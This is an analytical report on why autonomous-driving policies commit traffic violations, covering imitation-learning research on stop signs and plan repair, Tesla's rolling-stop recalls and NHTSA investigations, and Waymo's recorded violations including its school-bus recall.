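The most compliant policy braked more. On straight roads, 38.7% of its decisions were to brake and 4% were to accelerate, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the policies from the other two methods. The three rules penalise driving too fast, too close or without slowing, but not needless braking. Only the part of the reward that measures distance from the demonstrator's action discourages that. A higher pass rate could therefore come partly from more timid driving, which may be harder for the driver behind to predict.

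### Stopping at the sign, and only there

A developer can also replace the demonstrations with simulated lawful driving. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this for stop signs in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They built 3D reconstructions of real junctions from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and added a stop sign and stop line where the scene had none. A program then drove through each scene lawfully, and they rendered what the car's cameras would have seen.

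Unlike a recording with edited speeds, these scenes have camera images that match the new path, and a script controls the crossing cars.

The program aims to stop with the front bumper half a metre before the line. It waits for two seconds if the junction is empty, or until the crossing cars have cleared it. In the control scenes, the stop sign stands on the other road and the car should drive on. After each round of training, Luo and colleagues tested the policy, worked out which kinds of scene it failed in, and generated more examples of those. They did this for four rounds with two models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive:

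| Measure | AutoVLA before | AutoVLA after | ReCogDrive before | ReCogDrive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before the line | 0.100 | 0.897 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Waits for crossing traffic | 0.461 | 0.984 | 0.588 | 0.592 |
| Brakes needlessly in control scenes | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

To count as a stop, the planned path must include a full second in which the car moves less than 5 centimetres in each half-second, a speed below about 0.2 mph. A plan to roll through at 3 mph therefore fails. The bumper may be no more than 0.3 metres over the line.

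ReCogDrive learned to stop but hardly improved at waiting for other cars to pass. In about 40% of the checks with crossing traffic, it still planned to move forward more than a metre before the last car had cleared the junction.

The test set was also small, with its many variations coming from only two junctions with a stop sign facing the car. Luo and colleagues count ten independent approaches. ReCogDrive's rate fell from 0.659 after the second round to 0.457 after the third, then rose to 0.667 after the fourth, so the exact final figure is not very reliable. The improvement from zero is too large to dismiss, but it may not hold at junctions that look different.

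Luo and colleagues measured the stopping rate 1.5 seconds before the demonstrating program came to a halt. With the program's usual braking, the car is already slowing by then, travelling at about 8 mph and less than 3 metres from its stopping point. Both models receive the car's speed and acceleration as input, so they could have learned to finish a stop that the program had begun, which is the form of causal confusion that Bansal and colleagues warned about. The test would not reveal this, because the models never had to start braking themselves.

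The stop-sign test was also open-loop, and Luo and colleagues did not run a closed-loop version. Open-loop results can be misleading, as the same study shows with a second task, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Training raised AutoVLA's open-loop rate of collision-free plans from 0.261 to 0.579. But when the policy drove in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, compared with 35.6% before training. Further training in the style of DAgger, with the program as the expert, reduced collisions to 12.3%.

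Three versions of ReCogDrive each drove a van on a closed track as a child-sized dummy was pulled into its path. The original passed safely in 1 of 5 trials, and the version with open-loop training in 4 of 5. The version with further closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, passed safely in 2 of 5. Five trials per version are too few to rank them reliably.

The pedestrian task also shows why the control scenes matter. In its controls, the parked vehicle is there but nobody steps out. Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive with and without these scenes:

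| Measure | With control scenes | Without control scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free plans | 0.751 | 0.944 |
| Extra braking when the pedestrian appears | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| Progress when nobody appears | 0.669 | 0.224 |

The policy had learned to slow down whether or not anybody was there, and it responded less to the pedestrian than before. Without the control scenes, it looks much safer by the first measure. A third model, LAW, had a collision-free rate of 0.967 before any of this training because it barely moved.

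Dagda and colleagues had no comparable scenes, so their perfect yielding score could have the same explanation. The equivalent for stop signs would be a car that stops at every junction. It would never break section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code, but it would often surprise the drivers behind it.

Luo and colleagues' stop-sign results show that lawful demonstrations can teach a policy to stop where it previously did not, but they don't establish why it didn't stop at first. Many of the signs were added to the scenes, so a likely reason is a lack of suitable examples, which would make the original fault a learning failure. The drivers in the original recordings may also have rolled through real stop signs, but Luo and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

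### Checking and repairing plans on the road

Rewards and new demonstrations change what a policy usually does but can't guarantee that any particular plan is lawful, so a developer may also want to check each plan before the car carries it out.

If a plan fails the check, the car needs another one quickly. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes only the part of the plan that leads to the violation. The method uses German traffic rules written in temporal logic, including one that requires a three-second halt at a stop line.

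In one example, a four-second plan would break the stop-line rule after 3 seconds. The program first looks for a change that would satisfy the formula, such as staying behind the line. It then finds the last moment when the car can still leave the plan and comply, here after 2.4 seconds. It keeps the plan up to that point, calculates which positions the car could lawfully reach afterwards, and finds a smooth path through them that ends in a stop. It checks the new path against the rule before returning it.

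Lin and colleagues tested this on 150 scenarios and compared it with two methods that replan the whole path:

| Rule broken | Repaired | Replanned, better method | Time for one repair | Time for one replan, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 88 ms | 218 ms |
| Priority at a junction | 75.0% | 33.3% | 193 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Speed limit and following distance | 98.5% | 98.4% | 127 ms | 1,408 ms |

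Some of the advantage comes from how the competing methods represent a junction. One of them approximates the area where two paths cross with a larger shape, which often left it with no permitted path.

These results are directly relevant to copied violations because the program started from the path a perfect imitator would have planned. Each scenario is a recording from German roads in which a human driver broke a rule, and the program was given that driver's path. For stop lines, it could nearly always make the path lawful.

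However, the program found no lawful repair in a quarter of the priority cases, where a car on the road would need a fallback. It also used recorded positions of the other vehicles, which are more accurate than those a car's sensors would supply in traffic.

Repairing a plan may make a car more or less predictable. Lin and colleagues argue that frequent replanning makes a car behave inconsistently and confuses other road users, whereas repair keeps the beginning of the plan. But leaving the plan at the last possible moment tends to mean braking hard. If the car approached a stop line as if to roll through it, a driver behind would have little warning of the stop.

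A planner can also detect a coming violation too late to avoid it. For example, a car may be overtaking a long lorry when a "no overtaking" sign comes into range. A planner that looks two seconds ahead finds no violation until the car is too close to the sign to return to the right-hand lane in time, and by then every available path breaks the rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a network to estimate future rule compliance from the current situation. The training reward is the margin by which the car keeps or breaks each rule. A conventional planner then generates possible paths and uses the network's estimates to help choose among them. No part of the method imitates human drivers, so it does not copy their violations.

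Huang and colleagues inserted "no overtaking" signs into recordings of German motorway traffic. In one test, the network's estimate for the left lane began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, whereas a planner that checked only the rule reacted 50 metres before it. The extra 20 metres gives a car travelling at 25 metres per second another 0.8 seconds to move over. But the network received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away and the planner only up to 50, so some of the benefit may come from the longer range. The study has no figures for how often either version broke the rules.

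When a rule checker is used in training, it can run offline without a time limit, and the finished car needs no formulas, but nobody can point to the part of the network that contains the rule. A run-time check keeps the rule in a separate program that an inspector can read, and it works whether the violation was copied from human drivers or came from a failure to learn. However, the check depends on what the car perceives at that moment, and it leaves the policy's underlying habit unchanged.

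Better training and repair can also work together. Suppose a policy plans a rolling stop at 700 of 1,000 stop signs, and repair succeeds 98.9% of the time, as in Lin and colleagues' test. The repair program would have to intervene at 700 signs, and the car would still roll through about 8. If better training first reduced the planned rolling stops to 100, the program would have to intervene at only 100 signs, and the car would roll through about 1. This assumes that the car detects every sign. If a branch hides one, the policy may roll through it and the check may not trigger a repair.

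### Separating copied violations from learning failures

None of these studies measured how many of a policy's violations came from human demonstrators. Most demonstrators in the tests of rule rewards and stop signs were programs, and the red-light measure excluded cases where the human broke the rule. Lin and colleagues used real human violations but did not train a policy on them.

An experiment could separate the two causes. A developer would train the same network twice on recordings from the same junctions, once on all the drivers and once only on those who made a full stop. Both sets would need the same number of recordings and the same share made at empty junctions, or the second network might learn to stop only for traffic. Both networks would then drive in a closed-loop simulation, including control scenes in which the stop sign faces the other road.

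If the first policy rolled through 60% of the stop signs and the second through 15%, the 15% would be learning failures, because no driver in the second set rolled through a stop sign. The 45-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much of the first policy's rolling was copied from its drivers. Better-behaved demonstrators would help only with the copied part, so the developer would know which remedy to try first.

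## Tesla's rolling-stop recall and the later investigations

Only the developer could run that experiment on a car already in use, because nobody else has the recordings or the network. Outsiders have to rely on recall filings, complaints, crash reports and road tests, all of which exist for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, the version Tesla sells to car owners is driver assistance, not automated driving.

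### Seven conditions for a rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a small group of customers who were trying out FSD Beta, an early version of the system. The update introduced a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, lists seven conditions for it:

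- The function is enabled in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The car is approaching an all-way stop.
- The car is travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The car detects no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- The car detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- The car has sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road entering the junction has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

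All seven had to hold at once. If any of them failed, the car came to a complete stop.

The rolling stop was a design choice. Tesla wrote in the filing that the function "is designed to" let the car through without stopping, and Tom Krisher of the Associated Press later described the cars as programmed to run stop signs slowly. An engineer probably chose the speed limit for rolling, since it is an odd figure in miles per hour but equals 2.5 metres per second. A network that had learned to roll from drivers would more likely do so at a range of speeds, and there would be no reason for a menu setting to turn the behaviour off.

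The recall is therefore not evidence that a network learned rolling stops by copying human drivers. Tesla's engineers may have had human habits in mind when they wrote the function, but they chose to include the behavior. To remove it, Tesla only had to disable the function in a software update.

The function explicitly required a check for other traffic, so in that respect it was more careful than a copied rolling stop might be. It still violated any traffic code with a rule like section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code.

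Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the function on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The filing describes the decision as voluntary, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, a notice to customers in the United States and Canada, calls the recall proactive. The timing suggests that NHTSA's interest influenced the decision.

The recall covered all 53,822 cars that had the software. The number that ever rolled through a stop sign may be much smaller, because the function worked only where the profile settings enabled it. Tesla didn't name the profiles in the filing or say how many drivers used them.

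Tesla also stated that it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to the function. This is reassuring only if the cars made a great many rolling stops. If n attempts produce no crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n per attempt. Even if the cars had made 300,000 rolling stops, the true risk could still have been one crash in 100,000. The filing doesn't include the number of rolling stops or a comparable figure for full stops at similar junctions. NHTSA didn't quantify the risk either. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), it described the consequence only by stating that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

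### The recall of February 2023

A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, which were all those that had FSD Beta or were about to receive it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which the car could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened:

- going through certain junctions late in a yellow light
- the length of time the car stands still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else is there
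- adjusting its speed where the limit changes, given the signs it detects and the driver's speed offset
- leaving a turn-only lane to carry straight on

The speed offset is a setting with which the driver adjusts the car's speed relative to the limit.

Tesla and NHTSA described the stop-sign problem differently. Tesla wrote of the "perceived duration" of the car's stationary position. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reported NHTSA's complaint that the cars did not always come to a complete stop. Section 22450 requires a stop but sets no minimum time, so a car that never reaches zero speed breaks the rule, while one that stands still for a fifth of a second complies, even if a bystander could easily take it for a rolling stop. Neither description includes a measured speed or time, so a reader can't tell whether the cars stopped briefly or kept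 rolling.

According to Krisher, NHTSA found the problems during its own tests and concluded that "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" had created an unreasonable risk. On 25 January 2023, it asked Tesla for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February but did not accept the agency's analysis. Elon Musk, its chief executive, objected to the word "recall" for something the company could fix with a software update. Tesla had received 18 warranty claims that might be related, but knew of no injuries or deaths.

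The filing lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported", so the cause has to be inferred, and it probably differs between the four situations. Speeding that results from the offset is a design choice, because Tesla built the setting and the driver only uses it. Speeding past a sign that the car missed is closer to a learning failure. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that cameras "can miss a lot of things" and doubted that a software update could fix all the problems. If he was right, many of the problems came from the cars' perception.

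Leaving the turn-only lane could have the same explanation, or it could come from a mistake in hand-written code. Such a mistake doesn't fit any of the three sources exactly. Nobody chose it and no driver demonstrated it, but in practice it resembles a learning failure, because training on better-behaved drivers would not fix it.

### From a written function to learned driving

Both recalls came before version 12 of the software, which began to reach customers in early 2024. Tesla says that in this version it replaced most of its hand-written code for city streets with an end-to-end network trained on video of people driving.

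Tesla promised in the first recall that later releases would not contain the rolling-stop function either. The change to an end-to-end network makes that promise harder to interpret. With hand-written code, an engineer can check that the function is off. The network has no such function to switch off, and it could learn the same behaviour from recordings of human drivers without anyone deciding that it should.

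The rolling stop would probably return if Tesla trained on ordinary drivers and did nothing else, since only about half of the drivers in the rural Pennsylvania recordings came to a complete stop. If a car trained by imitation stops reliably at empty junctions, its developer has probably selected the recordings, weighted them, added a reward or put a check on the car's finished plan. Saying that the developer chose good drivers would not be enough to explain the stops, because a smooth and attentive driver may still roll through every stop sign.

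Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took field measurements of a Tesla at stop signs for *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, but they tested a different system, a feature of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance. They drove one Model Y in and around Madison, Wisconsin, at night to avoid disturbing other traffic, and recorded its position and speed ten times a second. The stop-sign tests consisted of 12 approaches to a single junction, three at each of four speed settings from 25 to 50 mph.

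They report that the car slows down, stops completely at a line drawn on its touchscreen, and stays there until the driver briefly presses the accelerator, so it can hardly make a rolling stop. This is also a design choice, opposite to the 2020 function that allowed rolling stops.

The study is weaker evidence of compliance than it may appear. Li and colleagues give no stopping rate. They define the behaviour as a complete stop, based partly on Tesla's documentation, and fit a mathematical model to the recorded speeds. Across all stops, including those at traffic lights, the model's typical error is 1.67 metres per second, or 3.7 mph. A model with that error can't distinguish a full stop from a 3 mph roll, though the recordings might.

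The same feature can also make the car hard to predict. When it approaches a green light with no car to follow, it slows down and prompts the driver to confirm that it should continue. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops. If there is another car within about 90 metres ahead, it follows that car through the light. A driver behind the Tesla has no way of knowing that its behaviour depends on how far ahead the next car is.

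### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, numbered PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document from its Office of Defects Investigation, counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The crash reports in the table below come from a standing order under which manufacturers must report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving:

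| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, not stopping fully for it or misreading it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows happen to add up to 58, but some complaints allege more than one kind of violation, so a single incident can appear twice.

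The table does not include rolling stops or ordinary speeding, the habits a network would be most likely to copy. The cars may still have been doing both. Owners complain when the car does something alarming, and an owner who rolls through stop signs may not even notice when the car does the same. A rolling stop at an empty junction also produces no crash report. Complaints and crash reports are therefore a poor way to look for copied violations, and the absence of rolling stops and speeding from PE25012 is only weak evidence that FSD did not copy them.

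Most of the red-light incidents look more like learning failures. In at least some of them, the car appears to have stopped completely at the light and then driven into the junction while it was still red. Human drivers who run red lights rarely stop first, wait and then drive out. One speculative explanation is that recordings of American traffic show many drivers stopping at a red light and then lawfully turning right. A network that learned to stop and then go, without learning that going depends on the turn, would run red lights even if every driver in its data had obeyed them.

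Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. A habit copied from drivers in general should show up at junctions everywhere, so repeated failures at one junction suggest a local cause, such as the position of its signals or an error in the map. Drivers in Joppa may often run that light, and Tesla's recordings may include them, but this explanation is less likely.

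The causes of the lane violations are harder to identify. Turning into a road past wrong-way signs is probably a failure to detect or interpret the signs, since hardly any driver does it on purpose. People fairly often cross a double yellow line to get around an obstruction, and some use a turn-only lane to pass a queue, so a network could have copied either. However, the 2023 recall already covered cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane. Because that behaviour existed before version 12, end-to-end imitation is less likely to have introduced it.

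The driver of a car with FSD remains responsible for obeying the law, and so has to predict what the car will do. NHTSA is asking whether the system acts so unexpectedly that the driver can't supervise it. Some owners complained that the car didn't warn them what it was about to do at a red light, and some moves into opposing lanes appear to have left drivers little time to react.

By 3 December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, or 80 reports in all. In October it had 58, of which 44 were complaints. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* understates the growth by comparing the 62 complaints with all 58 of the October reports. The increase doesn't show that the rate of incidents rose, because more people may have driven with FSD in the meantime, and news of the investigation may have prompted some of them to report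 older incidents.

The December figures come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter with eleven requests. For every alleged crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the car detected, whether this conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. NHTSA also asks for the miles driven with FSD engaged in each month, which it could use to calculate rates.

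Such timelines could narrow down the cause considerably. If the log of a red-light incident records a green light, the car misperceived the signal. If it records a red light and a plan to drive on, the car perceived the signal correctly and the fault lies in its decision. But the car could have copied that decision from human drivers or failed to learn the right one. The letter's eleven requests don't cover the training recordings or how the drivers in them behaved, so Tesla could answer them all in full without revealing which it was.

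Tesla originally had until 19 January 2026 to reply, and NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February. News reports sometimes mention PE25012 alongside another investigation, into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, the more serious stage that can precede a recall. Electrek reported at the time, in March 2026, that PE25012 was still running separately. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* listed PE25012 among the regulator's actions without mentioning any outcome.

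### Speeding in Belgium and in school zones

A test drive can detect speeding even if the car's owner would never complain about it. In 2026, the Belgian mobility organisation johanna.be tested a Tesla with FSD on streets with low speed limits. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* relays the results from the European Cyclists' Federation, which campaigns for cyclists and so has an interest in the findings. The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the cases tested in 30 km/h zones, at an average of 44 km/h. It also sped in 5 of 12 residential zones where children may play across the full width of the street.

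The difference between 30 and 44 km/h is large for anyone crossing the road. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier comparison of 30 and 40 mph, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres. After the same distance, a car that was travelling at 44 km/h has only just begun to brake and is still moving at about 42 km/h.

In 90% of the 30 km/h zones, the Tesla's screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, even when the car had read a 30 km/h sign moments earlier. This suggests that the car didn't retain the limit for the length of the zone, which would be a learning failure or a programming fault. An average speed of 44 km/h would be consistent with a car that took the limit to be 50. A Citroën C3 on the same test identified all seven speed limits, while the Tesla got one right, so the signs were legible.

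However, the displayed limit can't be the whole explanation. If both percentages refer to the same drives, the car displayed a limit of 50 km/h but stayed within 30 km/h in at least 35% of cases. Something else must have held it back, perhaps parked cars, a narrow street or slower traffic ahead. A network trained on people who choose their speed by the look of the street would behave similarly, and would also copy their speeding. Measuring the car's speed in zones where the screen shows the correct limit could help distinguish the effect of a misread limit from imitation of human drivers. If the car still drove at 44 km/h there, a misread limit would not be the reason.

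The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it. On one drive it tried four times to pass the same cyclist, and the supervising driver aborted each attempt. This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three sources of violation. In most places drivers may lawfully overtake a cyclist, so a network trained mainly on recordings from elsewhere could learn this lawful behaviour and break the law by repeating it in a Belgian cycle street. Removing law-breaking drivers from the data would not prevent this, so the developer would have to add recordings from Belgian cycle streets or give the car the local rule.

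In the test, the car wasn't aggressive in general. It usually yielded early to pedestrians and cyclists and left them space, and it slowed down for a cat in the road. A human driver can easily combine this kind of courtesy with a disregard for low speed limits, so the car's behavior is compatible with imitation but doesn't show that imitation caused it.

According to Jalopnik, the European Transport Safety Council found that two Tesla features, the speed offset and a "contextual max speed", don't comply with United Nations and European Union safety rules. It called on member states to reject both in a vote later in the year. The Council objected to the speeding Tesla allows, which would be a problem even if the car read every sign correctly. Like the rolling stop of 2020, the offset is a design choice that Tesla can withdraw, although the driver also has to choose to use it.

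On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a fleet of about 1,000 cars, four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate, and UA.News reports a deadline of about 21 January 2027.

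If the allegation is correct, any of the three sources could be the cause. Tesla may have permitted a margin above the limit. The car may have failed to detect that the school-zone limit was in force, since these limits often apply only at certain times of day or when a light is flashing. Or the driving system may have learned from drivers who don't slow down near schools.

### Missing and redacted records

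Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential, and it has done so extensively in the investigation of poor visibility. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found 55 documents in the public file, nearly all of which were either completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. If Tesla's answers in PE25012 are also redacted, NHTSA may learn why a car ran a red light without the public finding out.

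In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports. They also criticised Tesla's safety statistics, drawing on a Reuters investigation. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD moves into an opposing lane, the driver takes over, and the car hits something eight seconds later, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but doesn't include it in its own FSD figures. If the driver steers back in time to avoid a crash, neither count includes the violation.

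The basic facts can remain unclear even after a fatal crash. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but the record doesn't show whether it was FSD or Autopilot. The difference matters because, if it was FSD, the network may have missed the sign, or detected it and continued anyway. If it was Autopilot without the stop-sign feature, the car had no function for stopping at the sign, and the driver should have braked. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same uncertainty in three other cases, and redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can find out.

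The senators asked NHTSA to require reports of traffic violations, even when no crash follows, and of the distance driven. The reports would include rolling stops and speeding for the first time, and the agency could calculate how often they happen.

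## Waymo and other robotaxis: recorded violations and crash rates

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so nobody in the car can step in before it breaks a rule. When Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, it said in the filing which part was responsible, whereas Tesla gave no cause in its filing of February 2023. This makes the causes of some of Waymo's violations easier to identify, although most of the information comes from the company.

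### How Waymo trains and checks its driver

Waymo trains its driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. It also uses recordings from its cars on the road. An automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in these recordings, and Waymo then generates a better version of the same manoeuvre and adds it to the training data.

The company used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving its cars, but its driverless mileage is now far larger. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, those drivers were specialists who had to follow every traffic law and still reach the destination in a reasonable time. They probably rolled through fewer stop signs than the volunteers in rural Pennsylvania.

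Training on the cars' own driving doesn't necessarily remove a habit learned from human drivers. If a car learned to roll slightly at stop signs and the Critic doesn't flag this as a fault, the car's recordings contain the roll, and the next version of the policy is trained on them.

Waymo also checks each plan before the car carries it out. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate software layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates.

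This layer resembles the run-time checks that Lin and colleagues tested, but it is itself AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so an inspector may not be able to read its rules as they could read a temporal logic formula. Waymo's post doesn't list the laws the layer covers or give the number of paths it rejects.

### The shift to assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to always let the other car go first when both reached a four-way stop together, Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). By late 2025, a Waymo that got there first was more likely to take its turn.

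Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He argues that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco's busy streets without this change.

Some of this assertiveness is lawful. A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop is less polite than before, but it doesn't break a rule. However, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road, which is technically against the rules.

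Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around it, as a human driver would. Halder and colleagues' planner does the same because it ranks progress above staying in the lane. Ludwick presents this as a conflict between two rules, since a driver shouldn't obstruct traffic either, though a blocked lane is arguably a good reason to wait. Crossing the line is a design choice whether engineers wrote an exception or trained the policy to do it, because Waymo intends the cars to cross.

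David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, claims that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. He also claims, citing company data that SFist had not seen, that the changes have made the cars safer. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who rode along with the San Francisco Chronicle, noticed more anticipation and assertiveness, but his observation doesn't test either claim.

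Marc Schreiber, by contrast, told Bindley that as a pedestrian he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He was used to the older, more cautious cars. Both men could be right. A driver waiting at a four-way stop probably finds it easier to predict a car that takes its turn, but a pedestrian who expects a Waymo to wait until the crosswalk is empty will guess wrong, at least until he gets used to the change.

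Waymo's cars were already following local custom at crosswalks before these reports. In late 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler stepped into a marked crosswalk near his home to see whether Waymos would yield. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that more than a dozen drove on. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian means to cross, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't yield.

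Fowler took one step and then stood still, so a car could have predicted his intention wrongly, which would be a learning failure. The second part of Waymo's answer is more revealing, because a car that yields only when nearby cars do will break the law most often where human drivers do. Waymo may have programmed this behaviour, or the policy may have learned it from recordings in which cars in adjacent lanes tend to stop together. If the policy learned it, it would be a copied violation that Waymo knew about and accepted.

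### Rolling stops in the stop-sign data

Bindley also relays a story about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection but did not fully stop. The story came from a friend of the person she interviewed, so it is weak evidence. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. If both accounts are true, the car's failure to stop was not a design choice and came from either copying human drivers or a failure in learning.

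Recordings could test this much better than anecdotes. *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 44,000 encounters between Waymo's vehicles and stop signs, extracted from the Waymo Motion dataset. Each 9.1-second recording gives the car's position and speed ten times a second, along with the position of the nearest stop sign. Anyone could therefore find each car's lowest speed before the junction and count the full stops.

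Counting the full stops among the 44,000 encounters would need some care. A 9.1-second recording may begin after the stop or end before it, and either would look like a failure to stop. Li and colleagues also smoothed the speed data to remove noise, which could make a very short stop look like a slow roll. They submitted the study in January 2025, so the recordings predate most of the reports of assertive driving. A high rate of full stops in these recordings wouldn't show that the newer software stops as reliably.

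### An illegal U-turn and 589 parking tickets

In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. California's notices of noncompliance address this gap in the law.

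Waymo would not discuss individual incidents with Bindley, so the cause is unknown. The car may have missed the sign, or its map may have lacked the restriction. The driving policy could also have learned to make illegal U-turns from human drivers, but a missed restriction seems more likely because it would also explain why Waymo's check against traffic law did not prevent the turn.

Bindley herself describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling. Of all the reported violations, this looks most like a human habit, because many drivers do it and a developer gains nothing by permitting it. But the car may instead have decided to change lanes too late to signal, and one sighting isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

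San Francisco issued 589 parking tickets to Waymo's cars in 2024, and these too could have several causes. Some may result from a design decision to let the car stop illegally for a minute when no lawful space is free near a passenger, rather than drive on and make the passenger walk. Others may result from map errors, such as a missing street-cleaning restriction. The total doesn't show how many tickets had each cause, and most parking violations have little bearing on crashes.

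### Why cars drove past stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a bus stopped in this way. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

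NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. In the recall filing that followed, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Most of the cars received the release in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo that was waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus or to another priority vehicle. Features that keep the car from blocking such vehicles then took precedence, and the car drove on instead of waiting.

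The explanation does not involve habits learned from human drivers. The cause is closest to a design choice with an unintended result, because Waymo had built software in which moving out of another vehicle's way could take priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo's fix, which removed that priority, fits this reading.

The features had been in the software before the August release without causing this behaviour. The problem appeared only when another part of the software began to supply different predictions, so a test of the duties alone could have missed it. A developer who ranks rules has to test the ranking again whenever the predictions it uses change.

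Waymo installed the new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend its service in school districts.

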